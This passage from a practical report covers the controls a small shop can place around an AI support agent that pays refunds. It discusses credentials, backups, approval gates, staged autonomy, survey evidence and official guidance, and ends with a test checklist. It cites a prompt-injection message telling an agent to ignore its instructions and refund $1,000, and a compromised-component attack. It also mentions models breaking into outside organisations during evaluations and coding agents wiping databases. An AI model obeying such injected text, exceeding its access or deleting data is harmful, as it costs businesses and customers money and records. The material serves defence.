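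The harness can detect a new model or a changed tool automatically. It stores the model version and a hash of each tool's definition next to the stage setting, and compares them with the current ones at the start of every run. If either has changed, refunds need approval again. Podala Narasimha uses a similar check to isolate an outside tool whose description has changed. The hash stays the same if a provider changes how a tool behaves without changing its definition, so the shop also has to read the provider's announcements.

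New types of email are harder to detect. The harness can catch some with simple rules, for example if an email is in a language the shop hasn't tested, is about a new product line or has an attachment. An employee has to add others by hand, such as questions about presents in December.

The agent shouldn't always lose its authority over a single wrong refund. A shop that accepts a 1% failure rate should expect one about every 12 working days. Customers who receive too much money rarely write in, so the owner can't rely on complaints to count mistakes, and an employee still checks ten refunds a week after the agent starts to act alone. If 1% of refunds are wrong, four weeks of samples have about a 6% chance of including two or more mistakes. If the rate has risen to 5%, the chance is about 60%. The sample can therefore miss a decline in accuracy for a month or two, during which the caps limit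 the loss.

Podala Narasimha also describes faster triggers. His circuit breaker hands the work to a person after repeated refusals or several failed attempts to fix the same thing. The shop's alert on refused calls already does this.

The shop needs 37.5 working days to collect 300 refunds, so if it changed models every two months and restarted the count each time, the agent would spend most of its time at the approval stage. The shop can keep the old model for longer if the provider still offers it. It can also run the new model in shadow on the same emails while the old one continues to act, with an employee reading only the cases where they differ. If the models agree on 95% of 300 refunds, the employee reads 15 cases, which takes half an hour. This misses any mistake that both models make, so the employee should also read a sample of the cases where they agree.

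Any employee should be able to move the agent down a stage, but only the owner should move it up. Staff also have to be able to take the work back. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the task without AI, so the shop could switch the agent off for one day a month and answer all 40 emails by hand.

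## Why small teams leave controls out

A shop with six employees probably won't adopt every control described so far. Lack of time, money and staff is the usual explanation, and it clearly accounts for some omissions, since someone who works alone can't have a second person approve refunds. It is a less convincing reason for not narrowing a token's scope, which takes a few minutes and usually costs nothing.

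### What the surveys cover

Surveys give very different figures for how many small firms use AI, mainly because they cover different firms. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) covers 2,018 businesses in 12 countries, 92% of them with fewer than 50 employees. The OECD reached these businesses through Amazon, Rakuten and other companies whose platforms they use, so they were already comfortable with digital tools.

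Bitkom, a German digital industry association, surveyed 604 German firms by telephone in the summer of 2025 for *Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026). It left out firms with fewer than 20 employees, so the survey doesn't cover businesses as small as the six-person shop. *Künstliche Intelligenz im Mittelstand* (Zimmermann, 2026), produced for the German state development bank KfW, includes firms with fewer than five employees in its figures. *SME-TEAM* (Sarker, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) quotes Australian figures by firm size.

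| Source | Firms | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bianchini and colleagues, own survey | Platform users in 12 countries, 92% with fewer than 50 employees | 61% |
| Bianchini and colleagues, official statistics for 2025 | Small firms in OECD countries | 17% |
| Bitkom | German firms with 20 or more employees | 36% |
| Zimmermann | German small and medium-sized firms, including the smallest | 20% |
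| Sarker and colleagues | Australian firms with 0–4, 5–19 and 20–199 employees | 33%, 40% and 68% |

Bitkom's *Digitalisierung der Wirtschaft* (2026) reports that the share of firms using AI had risen to 41% by March 2026, and that another 48% were planning or discussing it.

Most of this AI use does not involve agents. In the OECD survey, 3.6% of the 1,240 firms that used AI had agents, which is about 45 firms. That number is approximate, because Bianchini and colleagues also give 3.6% as the share of firms that use either agents or customised tools across most of the business. Agents are much more common in technology startups. Bitkom's *Jedes zweite Startup setzt selbstständige KI-Agenten ein* (2026) reports that about half of 102 German startups had autonomous agents in their own business processes. Bitkom says this poll isn't representative either.

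These figures don't show which controls the firms put around their agents. The closest evidence is what firms told the OECD about their ordinary computer security. Of the firms that answered, 60% said they used secure passwords and 57% used two-factor authentication. Only 13% regularly reviewed which employees had access to their systems, 12% gave formal security training, and 7% had an outside expert assess their security at least once a year. Bianchini and colleagues class 46% of the firms as having no security measures or minimal ones.

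The sample of 2,018 makes these percentages look more reliable than they are. Each country counts equally in the average, although Japan supplied 1,376 of the respondents and Finland 23, so one Finnish answer weighs about as much as 60 Japanese ones. Nine of the 12 countries had fewer than 60 respondents each, and those nine make up three quarters of the average.

In the same survey, 39% of firms said maintenance costs made digital tools in general hard to adopt, and 38% named a lack of time for training. A German survey by the Bundesnetzagentur (2025), the federal network regulator, found that the challenges in using AI were lack of time, lack of skilled staff and legal uncertainty. Bitkom found that 43% of firms offered no AI training. So small firms report the shortages that the usual explanation relies on, but nobody asked whether a shortage had led them to leave out a particular control.

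### Seven constraints and what each one removes

The table matches each constraint to the control it is most likely to remove.

| Constraint | Control it tends to remove | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Few engineering hours | Narrow tools | Inferred |
| Little security knowledge | Credential scope | Direct in the PocketOS case, otherwise inferred |
| No second person | Independent approval | True by definition for someone working alone, inferred for larger teams |
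| Few runs | Evidence for promotion | Arithmetic |
| Little money and cheap subscriptions | Logs and access management | Inferred |
| Dependence on vendors' defaults | Scope and limits | Direct for the defaults, inferred for how many teams keep them |
| Pressure to ship | Restore tests | Direct evidence that firms skip the tests, inferred that pressure is the reason |

Narrow tools are the clearest example of a control that takes engineering time. The shop's refund tool needs six rules and at least twelve tests, while a general key to the payment provider works as soon as someone pastes it into a settings file. Both will refund the broken mug in a demonstration. The difference appears only when the model makes a mistake, and by then the team may have moved on to other work. Coding agents have made the tool less work to write, but somebody still has to know that it needs a rule about refunds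 the customer's bank has already made.

A team needs to know that it can limit what a credential gives access to, and that this matters. Lack of time doesn't explain a badly scoped credential, because the narrow option takes no longer to select than the broad one. PocketOS's founder says the company didn't know that a token it had created for web domains could also delete its data. In the OECD survey, 13% of firms regularly review access, which is a hint that such gaps are common, although the question was about access for employees, not software. For digital skills, 32% of small firms in the survey search the internet, 29% hire consultants, 24% ask people they know and 21% ask generative AI. Someone who searches for how to connect an agent to a payment provider will probably find working instructions, but these may well use the key with the broadest access.

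Independent approval needs someone who didn't build the agent and doesn't gain from its approval. Of the firms in the OECD sample, 74% were self-employed people or businesses with fewer than ten employees. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) divides the work around an agent into eight tasks, including permissions, quality monitoring and the decision to expand, and assigns them to business, IT, security and personnel owners and to management. At the shop, most of those roles would fall to the shop's owner, who wants the agent to do more and would also judge whether it has done well enough. Another employee can approve refunds but may hesitate to tell the owner that the project isn't working. Someone who works alone can wait until the next morning to approve refunds, which helps with slips of attention but not with mistaken beliefs about what the agent can do.

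A small team also has too few runs to learn much from them quickly. Koch and Wellbrock propose a 90-day plan for a firm's first agent, with 25 days of shadow runs, then 15 days in which a person approves each standard case, and then a decision on whether to expand. Those 40 days contain about 29 working days. The shop would handle about 230 refunds in that time, and if all were right, it could rule out a failure rate above 1.3%. A bookkeeper whose agent handles one invoice a day would have only 29 cases and, even if all were right, couldn't rule out a failure rate of 9%.

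The bookkeeper doesn't have to drop the approval, though. One approval a day takes a couple of minutes, so a firm with too few transactions to collect enough evidence also has the least to gain from dropping it. Low volume becomes dangerous only if the team treats the end of the trial period as proof that the approval is no longer needed.

Money matters most for controls that a vendor sells. Business software often includes audit logs, single sign-on and detailed access roles only in its more expensive plans. If such a plan requires at least 25 users, a six-person shop pays about four times as much per employee as a firm that uses all 25. The shop can log the agent's requests itself for almost nothing, but it can't create the vendor's record of what happened inside the vendor's system, or add a read-only role that its plan doesn't include. None of the surveys shows how many small firms go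 without logs for this reason, but wider budget pressure is better documented. German companies with 20 or more employees are often surprised by what AI costs, according to heise online's *Bitkom survey*.

Vendors' default settings are public. Some Cloudflare and Buildkite tokens have broad access unless someone narrows it, and LangGraph's default step limit is far too high to protect the shop. It is not known how many small teams keep such settings, but they probably depend on them more than large companies do, because 75% of the AI users in the OECD survey relied on off-the-shelf applications. A team that buys a finished agent can't put its own checks between the model and the payment provider, and can use only the limits that the vendor built in.

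Teams neglect restore tests because the agent works just as well without them. DIHK's *Künstliche Intelligenz, Souveränität und Resilienz* (2026), a survey by the German chambers of commerce, found that about 90% of firms make regular backups but only about 35% regularly test them. This is the best direct evidence that firms leave out one of the controls in the table. It doesn't show that small firms skip these tests more often than large ones, because the survey also covers companies with more than 1,000 employees.

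Half the firms in the OECD survey thought they risked falling behind competitors unless they used AI more. The share was about three quarters among firms already using AI and 44% among the rest. A team under this pressure may put off work that doesn't bring the launch closer, but no survey links the pressure to missing controls. A firm may instead skip a restore test because it has never lost data.

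### Frameworks for small firms

Several papers offer small firms a plan for adopting AI, and they mostly agree about what such firms lack. Their agreement adds little evidence, because none presents data on whether its plan works.

Koch and Wellbrock address agents most directly. They argue that smaller companies should aim for partial autonomy, ranging from an agent that prepares decisions to one that handles standard cases under supervision, and should add autonomy only as controls improve. Their minimum set has 14 governance measures, including a register of agents, a permission model, an audit trail and a switch to turn the agent off. They present this set as lightweight, which may be true for a firm with 100 employees. They say that the paper reports no new field study and that others still need to test the framework.

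In Koch and Wellbrock's scoring formula, a firm rates a process from 1 to 5 on nine points, such as frequency, ease of checking and business value, and adds the ratings. Risk is scored in reverse, with 1 for the highest risk. A process with the highest risk and top marks for everything else therefore scores 41 out of 45, and Koch and Wellbrock call anything from 38 upwards a strong candidate for a pilot. Paying large invoices could reach that score, although they elsewhere list autonomous high-value payments as an unsuitable place to start. They claim only that the score starts a useful conversation, not that it is mathematically precise. Before adding up any points, a small team should still decide what the agent must never do.

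*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Maturity in Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises*, by Sawang and Sornlertlamvanich (2026), is a conceptual paper that also leaves testing to later work. They argue that models of AI maturity assume a large company with formal committees and specialist staff, while a small firm depends on its owner's judgement and on outside vendors. They would therefore not equate good governance with formal procedures. This is a fair warning about the surveys, because an owner who reads every refund before it goes out has a real control but might tick none of the boxes on a questionnaire about security measures. But owners can oversee only what they see, so personal oversight does not catch a token with too much access that sits unnoticed in a file.

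Sarker and colleagues say that weak governance and security skills put small firms at particular risk, and propose a framework built on data, algorithms, human oversight and model design. Their paper is a perspective piece, and its Australian adoption figures come from other sources. In *A Framework for the Adoption and Integration of Generative AI*, Weinberg (2025) writes about firms with 50 to 250 employees and large enterprises, so his framework isn't meant for a team of six. He lists validation through case studies among the paper's contributions in the introduction, but says in the abstract that the framework still requires empirical validation.

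In late 2024 the OECD surveyed more than 5,000 small and medium-sized firms in seven countries, with representative samples in each. Its report, *Generative AI and the SME workforce*, found that a third or fewer of those using generative AI were training staff, setting internal guidelines or looking into the legal questions. A page of guidelines takes an hour or two to write, so lack of money is unlikely to be the main reason so few firms had written any.

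### Is a shortage of resources really the cause?

The OECD's security figures suggest that cost is only part of the reason small firms leave controls out. Adoption falls from 60% for secure passwords to 7% for a yearly outside assessment, which is consistent with cost being a factor. But secure passwords are free, and 40% of firms didn't report using them. Some of those firms may have had protections they failed to mention, as Bianchini and colleagues suspect happened with firewalls, but underreporting seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

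Leaving a control out can be sensible when little is at stake. In the OECD survey, 70% of the firms that used off-the-shelf AI used it to write marketing content. If a shop had an agent that suggested captions for photos of mugs, and an employee chose which ones to post, an approval gate with hashes and a quarterly restore test would be a waste of time. The surveys don't match a firm's controls to what its AI can do, so they can't show how often leaving a control out is sensible.

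Bianchini and colleagues found that firms in Japan with stronger security also used digital tools more extensively. This may be because firms protect themselves as they come to have more at stake, or because firms with more money buy both.

Low stakes don't explain why controls were missing in the cases that did the most damage, because PocketOS held its customers' bookings and DataTalks.Club held its students' coursework. A team also has to know what its agent can reach before it can decide that a control isn't worth having, and PocketOS didn't know this.

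**Misleading defaults.** A token page that hides the option to limit a token's permissions misleads large firms as easily as small ones. If defaults are the main cause, changing them should help even if teams get no more time or money. For example, Railway's 48-hour recovery period for deleted volumes protected every customer at once, including those who had never heard of the problem. Size could still matter, because a large company is more likely to employ someone who checks the settings. A vendor could find out by comparing the tokens that its small and large customers create, but the surveys include no such comparison.

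**Failures in well-funded organisations.** Anthropic has money and security staff, yet it disclosed in 2026 that its models had broken into outside organisations during evaluations that people had misconfigured. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed experienced developers, most of them in well-resourced organisations, who also settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

Koch and Wellbrock cite a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 68% of organisations couldn't clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. DIHK found that 17% to 18% of German firms with fewer than 1,000 employees had probably suffered a serious security incident in the past year, compared with at least 38% of larger firms. Large firms attract more attackers and probably notice more incidents, so the comparison doesn't show that their controls are worse, but it does show that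 a bigger budget isn't enough to prevent incidents.

A lack of resources is still a convincing explanation for missing independent approval and thin evidence, because knowing more doesn't give a team a second person to approve actions or another thousand refunds as evidence. It is also a plausible explanation for missing narrow tools and restore tests, which take hours that a busy team doesn't have. But it explains broad tokens and missing expiry dates poorly. A team with ten more free hours a week would still create a dangerous token if nobody knew to look for the narrow option. A one-page checklist or a safer default could prevent that.

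### Where a small team has the advantage

Koch and Wellbrock think smaller companies may be well placed to introduce agents, because decisions pass through fewer people and those responsible for a process are close to the daily work. They give no measurements, but their argument seems to fit the shop.

The support agent connects to only four systems, so one employee can list all its credentials in an afternoon. A company with hundreds of systems may never finish that list. The shop also has only one agent, so an unexplained refund has few possible sources.

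If something looks wrong, the owner can switch the agent off within a minute, without calling a meeting or asking another department. Unlike a reviewer at a large company, who would see only the order record, the person who reviews refunds may have packed the mug, and may know that the last delivery of boxes was too thin and that three more complaints are on the way. This knowledge helps with requests that code can't catch, where the customer's story is false but everything else about the refund is valid.

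The closeness of a small team also creates risks. Sawang and Sornlertlamvanich point out that an owner's beliefs have an outsized influence on what a small firm does with technology. If the owner is sure the agent is ready, there may be nobody in a position to object. And if only one employee knows which complaints are plausible, reviews get worse whenever that person is on holiday.

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) write in *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* that, in their experience, three or four people were enough to design, build and deploy production-ready agent workflows, provided the team included someone who knew the business. They argue that coding agents now do most of the programming, so the hard part is understanding the work and deciding what to delegate.

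The claim rests on the authors' own projects, and they describe only one in detail. A single engineer, helped by coding agents, built workflows for small tourism businesses that read booking emails and produce a daily plan and a transport schedule. The paper does not compare this with the work of a larger team. The evaluation consists of two prompts and two sample outputs, and does not measure the error rate or the time saved. Several of the authors work for consultancies or AI companies, which have a commercial interest in such projects.

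The sample outputs also contain mistakes that Bandara and colleagues don't mention. The transport schedule lists a passenger's airport pickup at 7.05, the minute the flight lands, and the hotel drop-off at 7.30, when the daily plan has the pickup starting. It also has the family back in the city centre at 12.15, although their farm visit ends at 12.00 and the drive takes 40 minutes. A coordinator who knows the airport and the roads would probably catch both mistakes, and the workflow gives staff the plan to review before they use it. Without that review, staff might expect the family back about 25 minutes too early.

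Bandara and colleagues also warn engineers against rigid specifications and strict constraints, which they see as habits from conventional software that make agents slow and brittle. That may be good advice for a draft schedule that a person will read, but not for the shop's refund tool, which depends on strict checks in code. The tourism project is evidence that one engineer can build a useful agent workflow whose output people check, but not that a team of three or four can safely let an agent spend money.

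## An order of adoption for a team with little time

Suppose the shop has a prototype that reads support emails and drafts replies, and one employee who can program. She has 40 hours to add the controls, and the owner will pay €100 a month on top of the cost of the model.

The shop can start with limited credentials and a backup it has tested by restoring, because these prevent the largest losses. Next come limits on spending, steps and time, then narrow tools, approval for actions that can't be undone, staged promotion, and finally alerts. Logging needs to be in place before approvals are added.

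### A plan for 40 hours

The hours and monthly costs in the table are estimates for this example.

| Control | Hours | Cost per month | Loss it limits | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate credentials with narrow scope and an expiry date | 4 | €0 | Deletion or theft through a broad key, which has no ceiling | A list of the systems the agent contacts |
| 2. A backup the agent can't delete, restored once | 4 | €30 | Loss of all order records, cut to one day's at most | An account with a second provider |
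| 3. A log and a stop procedure | 4 | €5 | Damage that continues after someone notices it | Separate credentials, so that staff can revoke the agent's alone |
| 4. Limits on calls, cost and time | 4 | €0 | A weekend loop, cut from about $900 to $10 a day | A database that keeps the counts |
| 5. A tool that reads only the sender's orders | 3 | €0 | Theft of other customers' details | A read-only order credential |
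| 6. A refund tool with value limits | 10 | €0 | Wrong refunds, cut from up to €80,000 a week to €500 a day | Written refund rules, and a payment key that stays in the harness |
| 7. An approval gate | 5 | €0 | Refunds that are valid but wrong | The refund tool, because each approval covers one exact call |
| 8. Shadow comparison, regression set and stages | 4 | €0 | About €1,000 a year for each 1% of small refunds that are wrong | The log and the approval gate |
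| 9. Alerts | 2 | €15 | A burst of unapproved refunds, cut from €500 to €250 | The log |

The plan uses all 40 hours and €50 a month. The other €50 could pay for point-in-time recovery or an extra user account with a limited role.

Credentials and the backup come first because the programmer will probably use a coding agent to help write the other controls, and coding agents caused the wipes at PocketOS and Wisp. The risk therefore begins before the support agent is running. These two controls are worth having even if the shop never uses a support agent.

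The log moves up from fifth place because nobody can investigate a bad draft without one. The stop procedure also has to exist before the agent starts running. Alerts can wait until the agent pays refunds without approval, because an employee sees every draft and refund until then.

Approval needs no programming at first. While the agent only drafts, an employee enters each refund by hand, so a person approves the shop's main irreversible action from the first day. The five hours spent building an approval gate make approval faster.

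The first five controls take 19 hours and must all be in place before the agent handles real emails, even in a shadow run. The agent can then start drafting. The shop also needs controls 6 to 8 before the agent pays its first refund.

### What the shop gets for its time

The programmer's time is assumed to cost the shop €60 an hour, and the time of the employee who answers emails €25 an hour. About 34 of the 40 daily emails suit the agent. If each draft saves two minutes, the shop saves 68 minutes a day, worth about €28. Model use costs about $7 a day (counted here as €7), and the backup and log cost less than €2, so the shop gains about €20 a day. The programmer's 19 hours cost €1,140, which the shop recovers in under three months.

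Letting the agent pay refunds adds a much smaller saving. Suppose an employee needs four minutes to enter a refund by hand and two minutes to review one at the approval gate. At eight refunds a day, reviewing instead of entering them saves 16 minutes a day, worth about €6 after subtracting the cost of the alerts. The 21 hours for controls 6 to 9 cost €1,260, which takes about ten months to recover. If the agent later pays without approval, the saving at most doubles.

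On the same figures, reviewing eight refunds a day takes 67 hours a year and costs about €1,700. If each mistake costs €50, the agent would have to get about 1.7% of small refunds wrong before its mistakes cost as much as the reviews. Requiring approval still makes sense until the agent has a long record without mistakes, and after that as protection against attacks.

### If the hours double

If every estimate is too low by half, the whole plan takes 80 hours. The first five controls take 38, so the agent can still draft within the budget. The other four take 42 hours and need about 20 months to save that much time. The order stays the same, but the shop should stop after the fifth control and let employees enter refunds by hand.

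The refund tool is the most likely to overrun because its rules depend on the order system and the payment provider. If only its time doubles, the total is 50 hours. The programmer shouldn't skip the restore test to make up the time. The shop can instead postpone the refund tool until she has another ten hours, and the agent can keep drafting in the meantime.

The estimates could also be too high. If coding agents now do as much programming as Bandara and colleagues say, the refund tool may take five hours to build instead of ten, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a damaged mug, go through each provider's token settings and wait for a restore to finish.

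### Build, buy or hire

Building all nine controls costs €2,400 in programmer time. With two hours of upkeep and €50 in running costs each month, the first year comes to about €4,400. The shop keeps full control of the refund rules but depends on one employee to maintain them.

A hosted agent platform may already include run limits, a log, approval screens and alerts. If it saves 18 of the 40 hours and half of the upkeep, the saving is worth about €1,800 in the first year, or €150 a month, and about €60 a month after that. The shop handles about 840 emails a month, so in the first year it could pay up to 18 cents per email, or about 35 cents if the price includes the model. The owner can check whether a provider charges by user, conversation or completed case, then compare its published price with these amounts. A platform that costs more could still be worthwhile if nobody at the shop can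 program.

The remaining 22 hours go to work that a platform leaves to the customer. The shop has to restrict the credentials it gives the platform, back up its orders, write down its refund rules and test the agent on old emails. It also has to find out whether it can enforce those rules in code or only describe them in a prompt.

Many platforms advertise "guardrails", which include models that screen messages for attacks. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a message telling an agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. A screening model may well catch that, but a polite, false report of a broken mug contains nothing suspicious. The guide says guardrails need to be combined with strict access controls and ordinary software security.

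Add-ons can give attackers a way in. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes a hypothetical support agent that uses another company's scheduling component and checks permissions only once, when it starts. An attacker takes over the component, uses those old permissions to reach account functions, and then moves on to the billing and refund agents. A shop that buys a platform should therefore switch off every connector it doesn't need and ask whether the platform checks permissions on each call.

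A team that uses free software still has to do this work. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes advice on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people control through chat apps. OpenClaw was released with limited security controls and permissive default settings. IMDA advises against using it with its default setup in critical systems, including those that handle sensitive data or financial transactions, which would rule out using it for the shop's refunds.

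An integrator is a person or company that connects an agent to a client's systems and sets up the controls. At an assumed rate of €120 an hour, 40 hours cost €4,800, and the shop's €100 a month wouldn't cover one hour of support. Koch and Wellbrock argue that a firm can't outsource its knowledge of how its own invoices and customer exceptions work, so the owner would still have to explain the refund rules and judge the results. They argue for using integrators but offer no evidence that projects with one turn out better.

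A strong candidate for integrator asks about exceptions, data ownership and how the work is done now before proposing a model. The contract should leave every account in the shop's name and require the integrator to hand over the code, the tests and the stop procedure. Otherwise the shop may be unable to revoke a key when the integrator is on holiday.

A shop with a programmer will probably get the most for its money by building the first five controls itself and paying an outsider for four hours of review, which costs €480 at the same rate. The reviewer should try to misuse the agent's credentials, because the person who set them up is the least likely to notice what she missed.

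### What official bodies recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote its guidance with CISA (the American cybersecurity agency), the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK (CISA, 2026). CISA announced it on 1 May. The guidance refers readers to the general AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that aren't sensitive. Read strictly, this advice excludes the shop's agent even if it only writes drafts, because it reads customers' names and addresses, and IMDA counts personal information as sensitive data. On a more practical reading, an agent that sees one customer's orders at a time and can't send anything is low-risk. Letting the agent pay refunds is harder to reconcile with the advice.

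In an appendix, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list what should be in place before an organisation introduces agents, including minimum privileges, credentials that expire when a job ends, rate limits and a tested plan for incidents. This supports the early part of the shop's plan except for the backup, which the appendix doesn't mention. But they say elsewhere that organisations should put reversibility ahead of efficiency, and a shop can't restore a wiped database without a backup.

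| Recommendation in the joint guidance | Can a firm of six follow it? | What the shop can do |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum privileges and expiring credentials | Yes | Create a separate key for each system |
| Human approval for high-impact actions, with people deciding which actions need it | Yes | Keep the payment key away from the agent, or use the approval gate |
| More autonomy in phases, and less after failures | Yes | Set a stage for each type of action |
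| Logs that agents can't change | Yes | Let only the harness write them |
| A tested incident plan | Yes | Practise the one-page stop procedure |
| Checks on third-party components | Partly | List every package and connector, and remove those it doesn't use |
| Simulated attacks by specialists | Partly | Run its own attack cases and try forbidden actions |
| Cryptographic proof that an agent is running unmodified code | No | Ask the platform or hosting provider |
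| Several independent monitoring systems | No | Use one outside service that notices when the harness stops |
| System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a formal study of how parts of a system interact | No | Keep the list of actions and their worst losses up to date |

The guidance has separate parts for developers, vendors and operators. An organisation that builds its own agent is both developer and operator, so it must also take the measures for developers, many of which assume specialist staff. If it buys an agent instead, it can ask the vendor for evidence that the vendor has taken those measures.

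IMDA gives more help with deciding what an agent may do. It separates the factors that make an error worse, such as access to sensitive data and irreversible actions, from those that make an error more likely, such as a complicated task or exposure to outside text. It also gives the example of Dayos, which sells an agent platform and uses it for its own IT requests. Dayos rated each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check the work.

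The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent doesn't handle the last 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate. It also classes access requests as fully reversible, although revoking access doesn't undo what someone has already read.

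The shop can answer the same three questions in a few minutes. A wrong €35 refund does little harm, but the shop can rarely get the money back. Dayos's automatic group includes only reversible actions, so the refund needs approval.

### Legal duties in the EU

According to Koch and Wellbrock, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure that the staff who work with them know enough about AI. A sensible way for the shop to meet such a duty would be to give everyone who reviews drafts or refunds an hour's training and keep a dated note of what it covered. The owner should check the article's current text first, because it may have been amended since Koch and Wellbrock wrote.

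The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) matters for the emails, the orders and the agent's logs. The owner should put these questions to a data protection adviser before the agent sees real emails:

- What agreement does the shop need with the model provider, and where does the provider process and store the emails?
- What must the shop tell customers about the agent?
- If the agent could refuse a refund by itself, what rights would the customer have?
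- How long may the shop keep the full text of a run and the shorter log?
- Who has to be told, and how quickly, if the agent sends one customer's details to another?

The shop doesn't have to deal with part of the third question because only employees can refuse refunds. It would still have to answer these questions if it bought a platform, and one more company would be handling the emails.

### When to keep the agent to drafts, or not run it

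The shop should limit the agent to drafting if nobody is available each working day to review refunds, or if the reviewer often misses planted errors. The same applies if the owner can't write the refund rules precisely enough for code to check, or if the business couldn't survive losing the daily maximum several days in a row. Low volume is another reason, because at two refunds a day the approval gate would save only four minutes, too little to make up for the work in any reasonable time.

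Koch and Wellbrock's design for a customer-request agent is stricter. The agent must pass all complaints, legal threats, price exceptions and requests about personal data to a person. An email about a broken mug is a complaint, so their agent could prepare the case but not settle it. Their invoice agent may release payments by itself up to a threshold, but they don't test where that threshold should be. The shop's €50 limit with approval is a reasonable compromise, but a shop that prefers the stricter rule on complaints loses only about €6 a day.

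Some conditions should stop the agent from running at all:

- Nobody has restored a backup successfully.
- The agent needs a key that reaches systems outside its task, and the shop can't put that key behind a narrow tool.
- Nobody who is at work while the agent runs knows how to stop it.
- Correcting the drafts takes longer than writing replies from scratch.

Koch and Wellbrock recommend measuring what they call "botsitting", the hidden time that staff spend correcting agents. An employee can time 20 replies written from scratch and 20 that start from an agent's draft. If the drafts save less than about half a minute each, the time saved is worth less than the cost of running the agent.

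There may also be a better solution than an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that an organisation first ask whether it can reduce or remove a repetitive process. If half the complaints are about mugs that broke in the post, stronger boxes would save the shop the emails and the refunds.

### A one-page checklist

IMDA recommends testing restrictions before deployment by attempting the actions they forbid. The programmer should run these tests with trial accounts and repeat them after any change to the control. If a test needs the live credential, she should use a test order that belongs to the shop.

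| Control | Test | It passes if |
|---|---|---|
| **Before drafting** | | |
| Credentials | Try to change the test order with the agent's live order key, and to read a live order with the trial key | Both attempts fail, and neither changes or returns any data |
| Expiry | Let a trial token expire, then start a run | The run stops and an employee gets an alert, without the agent seeing the error |
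| Backup | Restore the latest copy into an empty database, then try to delete a backup with the credential that writes them | The orders are all there, and the deletion fails |
| Log | Ask someone who didn't build the agent to explain one of yesterday's runs | They can name the email, the tool calls and the outcome |
| Stop procedure | Ask an employee other than the programmer to follow the page | No new runs start, and the agent's keys no longer work |
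| Run limit | Set the limit to two calls and send an email that needs more | The run stops after two calls, and the email reaches an employee |
| Daily limit | Use up a small test budget, then restart the harness | No new run starts |
| Reading orders | Send an email that asks for another customer's order | The tool returns nothing about that order |
| **Before paying refunds** | | |
| Refund limits | Request €51 on a large order, then €30 twice on a €35 order | Only the first €30 goes through |
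| Retries | Block the payment provider's response and let the harness try again | The customer receives one refund |
| Approval | Approve €30, then change the call to €35 | The harness refuses to pay |
| Expired approval | Leave a request unanswered until its deadline | The harness refuses it, and the email reaches an employee |
| Regression set | Run the old emails several times each | No run pays on an attack or the wrong order |
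| Stages | Change the model version in the settings | The harness holds every refund for approval |
| **Before paying without approval** | | |
| Alerts | Request six small refunds within an hour | The harness holds the sixth, and an employee gets the alert |
| Review | Plant 20 wrong refunds over several weeks | The reviewer refuses all of them |
| Record | Count the reviewed refunds since the last change of model or tool | At least 300, with no serious mistake |
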